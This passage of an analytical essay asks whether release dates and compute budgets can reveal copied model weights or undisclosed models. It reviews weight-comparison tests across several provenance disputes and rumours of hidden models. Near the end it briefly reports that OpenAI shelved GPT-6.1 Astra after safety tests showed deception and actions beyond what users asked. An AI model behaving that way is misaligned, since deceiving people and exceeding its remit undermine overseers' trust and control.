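The allegation about chips affects both kinds of timing argument. A large supply of fast chips would weaken Moonshot's defence, but it would also make it easier to believe that the company could have built K3 without copying, which would weaken any accusation based on a small budget. US officials who say that Moonshot had a large supply of the best chips can't also treat its success as surprising for a company short of computing power.

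## Disputes over copied weights in which better evidence appeared

Nobody outside Moonshot can yet say how much Fable contributed to K3, so that dispute can't show whether timing arguments tend to give the right answer. Disputes over copied weights are a better test, because weight comparisons or admissions later appeared in some of them. Six such disputes took place between 2023 and early 2026, and four now have a reasonably clear answer.

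### How weight comparison works

Two developers who pretrain from scratch start with different random weights, and training on the same data doesn't make those weights match. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model keeps much of its pattern of weights, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test with a known rate of false alarms. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements that could stand in any order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the unit in the other model that has the most similar weights. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle. The agreement is

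r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the position of unit i and the position of its partner. A perfect match gives 1. Unrelated models give a value close to 0, typically within about 1/√h of it, or 0.01 for a layer with 10,000 units. The researchers convert r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and combine the p-values of all the layers.

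The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. One of the related models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta had used for Llama 2. To look for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The p-values from the matching test ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, as expected for unrelated models.

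A copier could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after training, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. A more robust version pairs the two models' units twice, using two sets of weights that a copier would have to shuffle in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still detected the relationship after researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, though its p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee.

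Weight comparison can't detect distillation. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, measures the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for identical weights to about 1.571 (a right angle) for weights with nothing in common. The median was 0.141 between fine-tuned models and their originals. It was 1.568 between independent models, and the same between four distilled students and their teachers. So even if Anthropic published Fable's weights, comparing them with K3's would not show whether Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers.

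### Two young companies and Llama 2

The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded the Chinese company 01.AI in June 2023, according to TechNode (2023). By November the company had released Yi-34B, one of the best open-weight models of the time. That month a developer posting as ehartford on the model-sharing site Hugging Face pointed out that Yi had the same architecture as Llama, except for two components that 01.AI had renamed. The complaint was mostly practical, because software written for Llama didn't work with the new names. Richard Lin of 01.AI replied that the team had renamed parts of the code for its experiments and forgotten to change them back.

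News coverage turned this into a claim about where the model came from. In February 2024 the New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data. The timing seemed to fit that claim, since five months is a short time to found a company and produce a leading model.

Five months is long enough to train a 34-billion-parameter model, however. Training one on 2 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 2, takes about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 2,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation could do that in six days, and chips a third as fast would need 18 days. Hiring a team and preparing the data would have taken 01.AI much longer than the training run.

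A shared architecture, the plan for a model's calculations, is also poor evidence of shared weights. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, pointed out that most of the differences between Llama 2's architecture and the original 2017 design came from published work by other groups, including Google and the Chinese company Zhuiyi. 01.AI had assembled its own English and Chinese training data. The developer who made the complaint agreed, telling the South China Morning Post that models can share an architecture and still have "completely different" training data (*Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*).

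The weights support 01.AI. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with Yi-6B, a smaller model in the same series as Yi-34B. The pair scored 0.007 on AWM and 0.066 on HuRef, two strict tests of similarity. Models that share a base scored at least 0.996 on both. Yi-34B could in theory have a different history from Yi-6B, but there is no particular reason to think so.

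The French company Mistral was about as young as 01.AI. The Decoder reported that early in 2024 an unexplained model called miqu, with 70 billion parameters, appeared online and beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Users guessed that it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He wrote that Mistral had "retrained this model from Llama 2" as soon as it had its whole computing cluster, and that pretraining had finished on the day Mistral 7B came out (VentureBeat quotes the post).

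Zhu and colleagues confirmed the connection between miqu and Llama 2 70B from the weights. Comparing the two models gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest their software could report. Comparing Llama 2 70B with Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture but was trained separately, gave a p-value of 0.57.

Mensch's account also shows that a public date can be misleading. By his account, miqu's pretraining ended when Mistral 7B was released. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 342*, reported that release on 2 October 2023, about four months before the leak. Counting back from the leak would therefore make the access window about four months too long.

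Even the correct dates would not have settled where miqu came from. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so Mistral had roughly ten weeks. The same 2,000-chip cluster could pretrain a model of miqu's size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens in about 12 days, so Mistral could have either done that or built on Llama 2. It seems to have done both that year. Chen and colleagues found that a later version of Mistral 7B is as unlike Llama 2 as Yi is, scoring 0.007 and 0.028 on the two strict tests.

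Somebody who distrusted any new company with a strong model would have been right about miqu and wrong about Yi and Mistral 7B.

### A $500 model and a much more expensive one

On 29 May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. According to Global Times, they claimed it rivalled GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, and that others could train it for less than $500.

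At $2 per GPU-hour, $500 buys 250 hours on one chip. At 400 trillion operations a second, that is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters, the smaller size of Llama 3, on about 7.5 billion tokens. That is far too little to pretrain a good language model but could be enough to teach an existing one to read images. The team must therefore have started from existing weights, which was already clear from the model's name. The price gave no reason to suspect that those weights came from anything other than Llama 3.

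Users soon noticed that Llama3-V's code looked like a reformatted version of the code for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Yicai Global reported that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, ancient Chinese texts on bamboo strips, and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, told Xinhua that the team's scanned and annotated data "has never been made public" (quoted in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*).

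That is far better evidence than the price, because the Stanford team's model could hardly have learned this skill anywhere else. The team could have trained its model on MiniCPM's answers instead of copying the weights, but the identical configuration file makes copying the simpler explanation. The two students apologised within a week and took the model down. They admitted that the architecture was "very similar" (South China Morning Post). Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that they also admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. Neither report quotes them saying they had copied the weights.

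In March 2026, the American software company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model whose compute budget would have wrongly suggested that it was trained from scratch. Users found references to Kimi in the model and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest came from Cursor's own training (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) gives the base model's share as a quarter of the pretraining, a slightly different claim.

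If K2.5's training took about as much compute as K2's pretraining, 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Cursor must have used about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own, almost as much as the low estimate for pretraining K3. If K2.5's total also includes the earlier training of K2, Cursor's share would be about twice as large. Either way, an outsider who saw Cursor's computing bills would have concluded that the company could have pretrained a model like K2 at least three times, and might have stopped suspecting that it had used someone else's model.

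Cursor's share of the total compute later rose to 85% with Composer 2.5, which followed on 18 May, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). Cursor says that this model started from the same K2.5 checkpoint. Heavy use of compute shows only how much training a developer did after the starting point, although developers sometimes offer it as proof of original work.

Cursor had permission to use K2.5. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated the company and explained that Cursor used the model through the hosting firm Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The complaint was that Cursor had not told its users it was using K2.5.

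### A correlation of 0.927

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows the risk of relying on a weak statistical test as the better evidence. Huawei published the model on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means converting a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

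In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues compared Pangu's weights with Qwen's. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices, which control how the model relates one token to another. This gave four curves for each model, showing how widely the weights spread at each depth. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. They reported that the correlations for most pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.7.

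Huawei responded on 5 July that it had developed and trained Pangu on its own Ascend hardware and had followed the rules for using other people's open-source code (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The Decoder reported that Huawei specifically denied continuing to train another company's model, and that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

The average of 0.927 is less unusual than HonestAGI thought. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of test to 27 pairs of models from different developers. Fifteen of the pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored higher than the Pangu and Qwen pair. The table gives those five and the pair from the Yi dispute.

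| Unrelated pair | HonestAGI's kind of test | HuRef | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.956 | 0.385 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 0.952 | −0.019 | 0.006 |
| Yi-6B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.933 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B | 0.931 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.928 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B | 0.890 | 0.066 | 0.007 |

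The test probably gives unrelated models high correlations because it reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per curve. If the spread of the weights grows gradually with depth in both models, their curves rise together and are highly correlated, just as the heights of any two growing children are. The strict tests compare the directions of the weights, so a match is much less likely to be a coincidence. Even HuRef gives one unrelated pair a score of 0.385, though, so a moderate score on a single test is not proof of copying.

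If every upcycled model and 5 in 27 unrelated pairs scored at least 0.927, Pangu's score would multiply the odds of copying by about five. That would be evidence of copying, but not proof. The 27 pairs come from only eight models, so the true rate of false alarms could be quite different.

HonestAGI also found that Pangu's feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, resembled Qwen's, but the researchers judged how unusual this was by comparing Qwen2.5-14B with just one other model. They also showed that their curves hardly change when a developer fine-tunes a model. This makes the test good at identifying related models, but it doesn't help if the test also matches unrelated ones.

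Dates and budgets could not have settled this dispute. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, eight months before the date on Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), so Huawei had plenty of time to use it. HonestAGI also accepted Huawei's statement that it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and supposed only that it had started from Qwen's weights. Huawei would have done the same amount of training on either account.

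That much training would also make it hard to detect that one model came from another. Ritch measured nine pairs in which a developer had continued pretraining an existing model, and their median distance was 1.441, close to the 1.568 of unrelated models. Ritch also compared two runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that started from the same weights and trained on nearly the same data. Their distance grew from 0 to 1.46 after 4,000 steps and reached 1.55 by the end. If a strict test found no connection between Pangu and Qwen, Huawei might still have started from Qwen and trained long enough to hide it. A clear match would be much more informative. Huawei published Pangu's weights, so outsiders can run such a test without the company's help.

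### A similarity of 0.99

In January 2026, the Korean company Upstage faced a similar accusation that it had derived Solar Open, a model with about 100 billion parameters, from GLM, Zhipu's series of open-weight models. The accusation was based on an analysis that found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between some of the two models' weights. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

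Upstage had used another company's weights before. It made Solar 10.7B by expanding Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48 and documented this openly, and *FNF* (2026) uses the model as a test case for detecting reused weights. That history made the accusation easier to believe but provided no evidence about the new model. The dates could not settle the question either, because GLM models had been available long enough for Upstage to use one.

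The Korean company Sionic AI re-examined the figure in Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The 0.99 came from the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through each layer. In many language models these weights are nearly all positive and close together, and that alone produces a high similarity. For two unrelated lists of numbers with the same average m and standard deviation s, the cosine similarity is approximately

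m² ÷ (m² + s²)

If the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives 0.99 even for unrelated models. Subtracting the average from each list before comparing them would lower the result to about 0. Sionic AI concluded that 0.99 has to be judged against the similarity of other pairs of models.

This explanation doesn't depend on how anyone interprets Upstage's training logs. It removes the reason for the accusation, though it doesn't prove that Upstage trained the model from scratch.

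The subtraction would not have fixed HonestAGI's test, because a correlation already subtracts the average, and the coincidental match came from the shape of the curves. *FNF* reports that CKA, a standard way to compare the internal signals of two networks, also gives high scores to clearly unrelated models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared seven tests on versions of GPT-2. Three tests based on weights separated descendants from other models perfectly, while a test based on singular values (a summary of each weight matrix) did much worse. A test's record on models of known origin is therefore more useful than a striking score.

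### Evidence in the order of the training data

A newer kind of test looks for traces of the original model's training data. Language models remember what they read late in training better than what they read early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test for descent. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has written over, leaving traces of the older text.)

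The developer of the original model samples passages from its training data and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. It then checks whether passages that came later in the original model's training tend to score higher. If the developer shuffled its data before training, as is usual, an unrelated model's scores won't follow that order except by chance, even if it trained on the same text. Any correlation beyond chance is therefore evidence of descent. With 100,000 passages, chance would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.003 in either direction.

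The researchers ran this test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less. They also compared two Pythia models trained on similar data in different orders. The correlation was clear for the model trained in the recorded order and almost absent for the other.

The test uses the suspect model's token probabilities, not its weights, and the developer can estimate those probabilities from ordinary answers if a service doesn't supply them. But the test also needs the original model's training data in the order it was used, which most companies keep secret. Alibaba could run the test on Pangu and Zhipu could run it on Solar Open, but outsiders would have to trust the result or persuade the companies to share the data. Experiments on fine-tuned models also don't show that the traces would survive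 training on another 13 trillion tokens.

Another version of the test needs only text. The developer repeats the last part of its training run, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order each time. It then checks whether its real model assigns the suspicious text a higher probability than the repeated versions do. Kuditipudi and colleagues could recognise text from a model this way with a few hundred tokens. A method that requires no retraining needed several hundred thousand.

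This version might even help detect distillation. If part of Moonshot's fine-tuning data became public, Anthropic could in principle test whether Claude had written it. Cleaning or rewriting the answers would make that harder. The researchers did not test this use.

### How the timing arguments fared

The table gives the view that an outsider might have taken in each dispute from dates and budgets alone.

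| Model | Claim | What dates or budgets suggested | Better evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, 2023 | 01.AI built it on Llama 2 | copying, because the company was five months old | same architecture, but a smaller Yi model's weights don't match Llama 2's | 01.AI agreed to restore two names; no sign of copied weights |
| miqu, 2024 | the leaked model was Mistral's | copying, because the company was less than a year old | the chief executive's admission and a match with Llama 2's weights | Mistral confirmed that it had started from Llama 2 |
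| Llama3-V, 2024 | the team copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | borrowed weights, but not whose | same configuration file, unpublished skill and mistakes | two students apologised |
| Pangu Pro MoE, 2025 | Huawei built it from Qwen2.5-14B | nothing either way | a correlation that unrelated models can also reach | Huawei denied it; unresolved |
| Solar Open, 2026 | Upstage derived it from GLM | nothing either way | a similarity that unrelated models can also reach | the accusation lost its main support |
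| Composer 2, 2026 | Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5 | independent work, because Cursor did most of the training | references to Kimi and Cursor's admission | licensed use that Cursor had not disclosed at first |

Dates and budgets suggested the correct answer for miqu and Llama3-V, suggested the wrong one for Yi-34B and Composer 2, and were inconclusive for Pangu and Solar Open. Two correct answers out of four is the expected result of random guessing, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 93%. Whether Llama3-V should count is debatable, because its name already disclosed the use of Llama 3, and excluding it lowers the score to one out of three.

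The sample is also biased. These disputes became public because somebody noticed something odd, such as two renamed components or a reference to Kimi. The sample omits developers who copied weights and hid it well, and the many who trained their own models and never attracted suspicion. Someone who always answered "copied" would be right more often in this sample than among models in general.

The timing arguments in the table are also largely reconstructions, because the accusers mostly started from code, weights or a model's behaviour. It is easy to reconstruct a bad argument once the answer is known. None of the six disputes involved distillation from a closed model or depended on a defence like Randy Xia's, that a model came out too soon after its alleged source to have been derived from it, so they are better evidence about suspicions based on speed and cost than about the defence of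 K3.

A fairer test would start with models that nobody had chosen because they were notorious. Ritch checked 101 models on Hugging Face against the parent models listed on their pages, and found two whose weights showed no connection to the listed parent. A researcher could take models like these, add some trained from scratch, and ask people to judge each one's origin from dates and budgets before seeing the weight comparison. About 20 models would usually be enough to distinguish arguments that are right 80% of the time from guesses.

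## Whether dates and budgets can reveal undisclosed models

Critics sometimes suspect a developer of holding a stronger model than any it has released. Unlike the accusers in the disputes over copied weights, they have no model to examine. They usually point to one of three signs: a long time without a major release, far more chips than the developer's announced models needed, or a smaller model that performs better than its budget seems to allow, as if it had been trained with the help of a larger, hidden model.

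The weakest form of the claim, that a developer has a better model than any it has released, is often true. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage before external release. If a developer releases a new flagship every three months and uses each one internally for six weeks first, it has a better model than the public does about half the time. The claim is worth arguing about only if the hidden model is much stronger than the released ones or has stayed hidden for much longer than usual.

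### From the end of training to release

The usual delay is somewhere between several weeks and several months, judging by the few models for which there are dates.

| Model | End of training, or first internal use | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training ended in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about seven months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | training ended by about late April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | at least seven weeks |
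| GPT-4.5 | training ended around September 2024 (an outside estimate) | 27 February 2025 | about five months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | internal use of an early version began on 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | six weeks |

These intervals don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI spent much of GPT-4's seven months on further work to make the model safer and more useful, while Anthropic may still have been training Mythos when its staff began using it. The GPT-4.5 date comes from Epoch AI, which thinks the training run probably lasted from May to September.

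GPT-4 also shows that a developer may already have a better model than the one it has just released. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, it had already had the stronger GPT-4 for about three months.

A long gap is weak evidence too, because a developer may have nothing worth releasing. In late 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had been training a successor to GPT-4 called Orion, and that it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes one of these reports. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI did have a hidden model during the gap, but it was a disappointment, and the press had already reported on it.

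### The missing Claude 3.5 Opus

The best-known rumour of this kind was about Anthropic. The company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, on 20 June 2024 (Daring Fireball, *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, 2024) and said that a larger Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. On 22 October it released an upgraded Sonnet and claimed improvements across the board (Mowshowitz, *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*), but it never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

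On 11 December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws*, an article for SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it performed well, but that Anthropic had kept it back and used it to improve Sonnet. Opus had supposedly written training examples and served as a reward model, which scores the answers of the model being trained during reinforcement learning. They argued that Anthropic kept Opus back because a large model is expensive to run, and the company could do better by selling a cheaper model that had learned from it. They stated all this as fact, without naming a source alongside it.

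The dates allowed enough time to train 3.5 Opus and use it to help with the October upgrade. Anthropic charged five times as much for Opus models as for Sonnet models at the time, so 3.5 Opus might have taken about five times as much compute to train. If Sonnet cost $30 million, Opus would have cost $150 million, or 75 million GPU-hours at $2 each. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could do that in about two months, and one of 20,000 in about five. If Anthropic had started at the end of April, the larger cluster would have finished by July, well before the upgrade. The smaller one would have finished only about three weeks before it, which is very tight.

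Sonnet's improvement also seemed to support the story, though a model can improve this much without a stronger teacher. The upgraded Sonnet solved 49% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, compared with 33% for the June version, at the same price. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved as much through reinforcement learning alone.

Patel and colleagues say that user data also went into the upgrade. But Daring Fireball quotes a June statement in which Anthropic said that it had never trained its generative models on customers' data and would not do so without their explicit permission. Anthropic might have obtained permission from some users by October, so the conflict counts only slightly against the rumour.

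### Amodei's denial

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the rumour on 29 January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the essay in which he also called V3's cost unsurprising. To argue that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American developers billions, he disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train" and that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months before the essay. He added that it "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Willison, who follows AI releases closely on his blog, had not seen these details before.

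The dates are good evidence against one version of the rumour. Nine to twelve months before the essay is late January to late April 2024. Anthropic couldn't have used 3.5 Opus to teach a model that finished training by the end of April unless 3.5 Opus was already finished by then.

But the SemiAnalysis article was about the October upgrade. Anthropic presumably did the extra training for that version in the summer or autumn, three to seven months before Amodei wrote. His dates therefore fit only the original June version. He also says in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which matches the June release. Read strictly, his denial could be true even if Anthropic had used Opus to train the upgrade.

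A broader reading is just as natural. Amodei says he is contradicting "some rumors", and the most prominent one was about the upgrade. "In any way" would also be an odd phrase to use if he were quietly leaving that version out. He may have given the dates of the main training run without thinking of the later work.

On either reading, he denied only that a larger model had helped to train Sonnet, not that 3.5 Opus existed. In the same essay he says AI companies sometimes use their extra chips to train larger models that are not ready yet or need more than one attempt. A finished but disappointing 3.5 Opus would fit that description.

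The cost he gave helps more in rebutting the claim that Sonnet was too good for its budget. At $2 per GPU-hour and 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, $30 million pays for about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate for GPT-4. Anthropic trained Sonnet about 20 months later. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, Sonnet's training compute was equivalent to about six times GPT-4's. Even without an undisclosed teacher model, Sonnet should therefore have beaten GPT-4 comfortably, as it did.

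That argument depends on Amodei's own cost figure, which outsiders couldn't check because Anthropic had not published Sonnet's size, the number of tokens it trained on or the number of chips it used. They could confirm the release dates, Sonnet's price and its benchmark scores, and compare his dates with the model's training data cutoff, which Anthropic gave as April 2024. The cutoff fits his account only if training ended near the end of the period he gave. The $30 million would also leave out the cost of any teacher model, as V3's budget did.

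A resemblance between Sonnet and Opus would not help either, because Anthropic trains both to be Claude. Only people with access to Anthropic's training data could tell whether an unreleased model wrote part of it.

An outsider can easily get training dates wrong, as Amodei did when he wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. The run was long enough that it must have begun by about the end of October.

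Amodei was in a position to know about Sonnet, though. He also had a motive for the denial, because an expensive teacher would have undermined his comparison between Sonnet's cost and V3's. Still, many of his employees would have known if it was false. His denial is fairly strong evidence about the June model and somewhat weaker evidence about the October one. It conflicts with Nathan Lambert's belief that Anthropic made Sonnet so good by distilling it from versions of Opus, if Lambert had this generation in mind. The dates and budget can't settle the matter, though Anthropic's records could.

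### What spare computing power shows

Large AI companies have far more computing power than their announced models need, and they use some of it to train other models, but most of that training is not for a secret flagship. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' total research and development spending on compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

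| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

R&D compute that isn't spent on the final runs of released models goes to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and tests of ideas that may not work. It also goes to models that the developer never releases, so it could include a hidden model. But this remainder was more than three quarters of R&D compute at all three companies. If developers with and without an important hidden model both have a large remainder, finding a large remainder hardly changes the odds that a developer has such a model.

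The remainder is also too large and too uncertain to reveal a hidden model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million, so OpenAI's remainder of $4.5 billion could have paid for 11 more runs of that size. With all three inputs at the low end, the run would have cost $130 million, and with all three at the high end, $1.2 billion. An outsider who doesn't know where in that range the true cost falls couldn't notice a missing $400 million.

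The total is also uncertain. It comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter of the year. OpenAI spread the cost of some research compute over "multiple years" and counted $1 billion of it in 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. If the correct number was three, OpenAI spent another $1 billion, enough to train two undisclosed models as expensive as GPT-4.5.

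Converting the spare dollars into operations adds another error. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and many jobs fail. Someone who assumes that OpenAI used the whole $4.5 billion as efficiently as a final run will overestimate the size of any hidden model.

In 2025, anyone who relied on spare compute would also have wrongly inferred that OpenAI was training a much larger secret model. OpenAI's R&D spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, yet Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found better ways to use post-training, and scaling them up further would have delayed GPT-5 in a competitive market. Meanwhile, the extra spending could go to experiments.

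Budgets are better at ruling out extreme rumours. OpenAI's entire R&D compute budget for 2024 would have covered about 12 runs the size of GPT-4.5, so it could not have secretly trained a model with 100 times GPT-4.5's compute that year, even if it had cancelled all its other research. Outsiders can set this limit without knowing how the company used its chips. The limit rises quickly, though. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, although that total also includes the cost of serving customers.

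### How hidden models came to light in 2026

Several unreleased or restricted models became public knowledge in 2026, so we can ask whether dates or budgets would have revealed them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally 19 days later. Release dates showed no suspicious gap, so anyone watching them would have thought Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) later described Mythos as the company's most capable model to date, with a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores. The developer's blog post *Claude Mythos* (2026) says that an accidental data leak revealed the model nine days before Anthropic confirmed it on 7 April. If so, Anthropic had been using it for almost five weeks before outsiders knew it existed.

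Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. Someone who expected the developer with the most compute to have the strongest hidden model would have looked at OpenAI first, but the model that leaked was Anthropic's. OpenAI may also have had a strong hidden model.

The release record was even less informative about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and the company released two more GPT-6 models later that month, a pace that *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) calls "breakneck speed". On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model had shown too much deception and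 had gone beyond what people asked it to do.

The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to do more complex tasks with less human help, so it was a stronger model in at least one respect. Its compute might not have stood out either. If OpenAI made it by training GPT-6 Astra further, as the version number suggests, it did not need another long pretraining run. Without the newspaper report, the best public clue would have been the skipped version number when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November.

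The third model became known through a mathematical result. In October, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is for computers. Anthropic said that an internal Claude research model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The company posted the result 11 days later. It didn't name the model or say whether it was an early version of a planned release.

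The discovery itself used very little computing power. The unreleased model wrote 14 million tokens, which would cost $700 at Fable's price of $50 per million. Even if the unreleased model was many times as expensive to run, the expense would have been too small to find in Anthropic's budget. The proof shows that the model was very capable, which no date or budget could have shown. It doesn't show how far ahead of Anthropic's public models it was, because a public model might have found the algorithm too.

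A developer can also restrict an ability without having a separate model to hide. Anthropic did this openly with Fable, whose less restricted version is Mythos 5. One training run produced both, so the training time and compute would have looked the same if Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 secret.

A leak, a newspaper report and a published proof revealed these models, and dates and budgets would have revealed none of them. A leak had also exposed Mistral's miqu in 2024. These are only the hidden models that outsiders eventually learned about, so they can't show how many others remain hidden or for how long.

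Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a developer's wording than from its release schedule. OpenAI rates its models on whether they could speed up AI research. In November it called GPT-6.2 Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" to reach the High level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The word "externally" may imply that an earlier internal model reached that level, or it may just be careful drafting. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal test results to know which.
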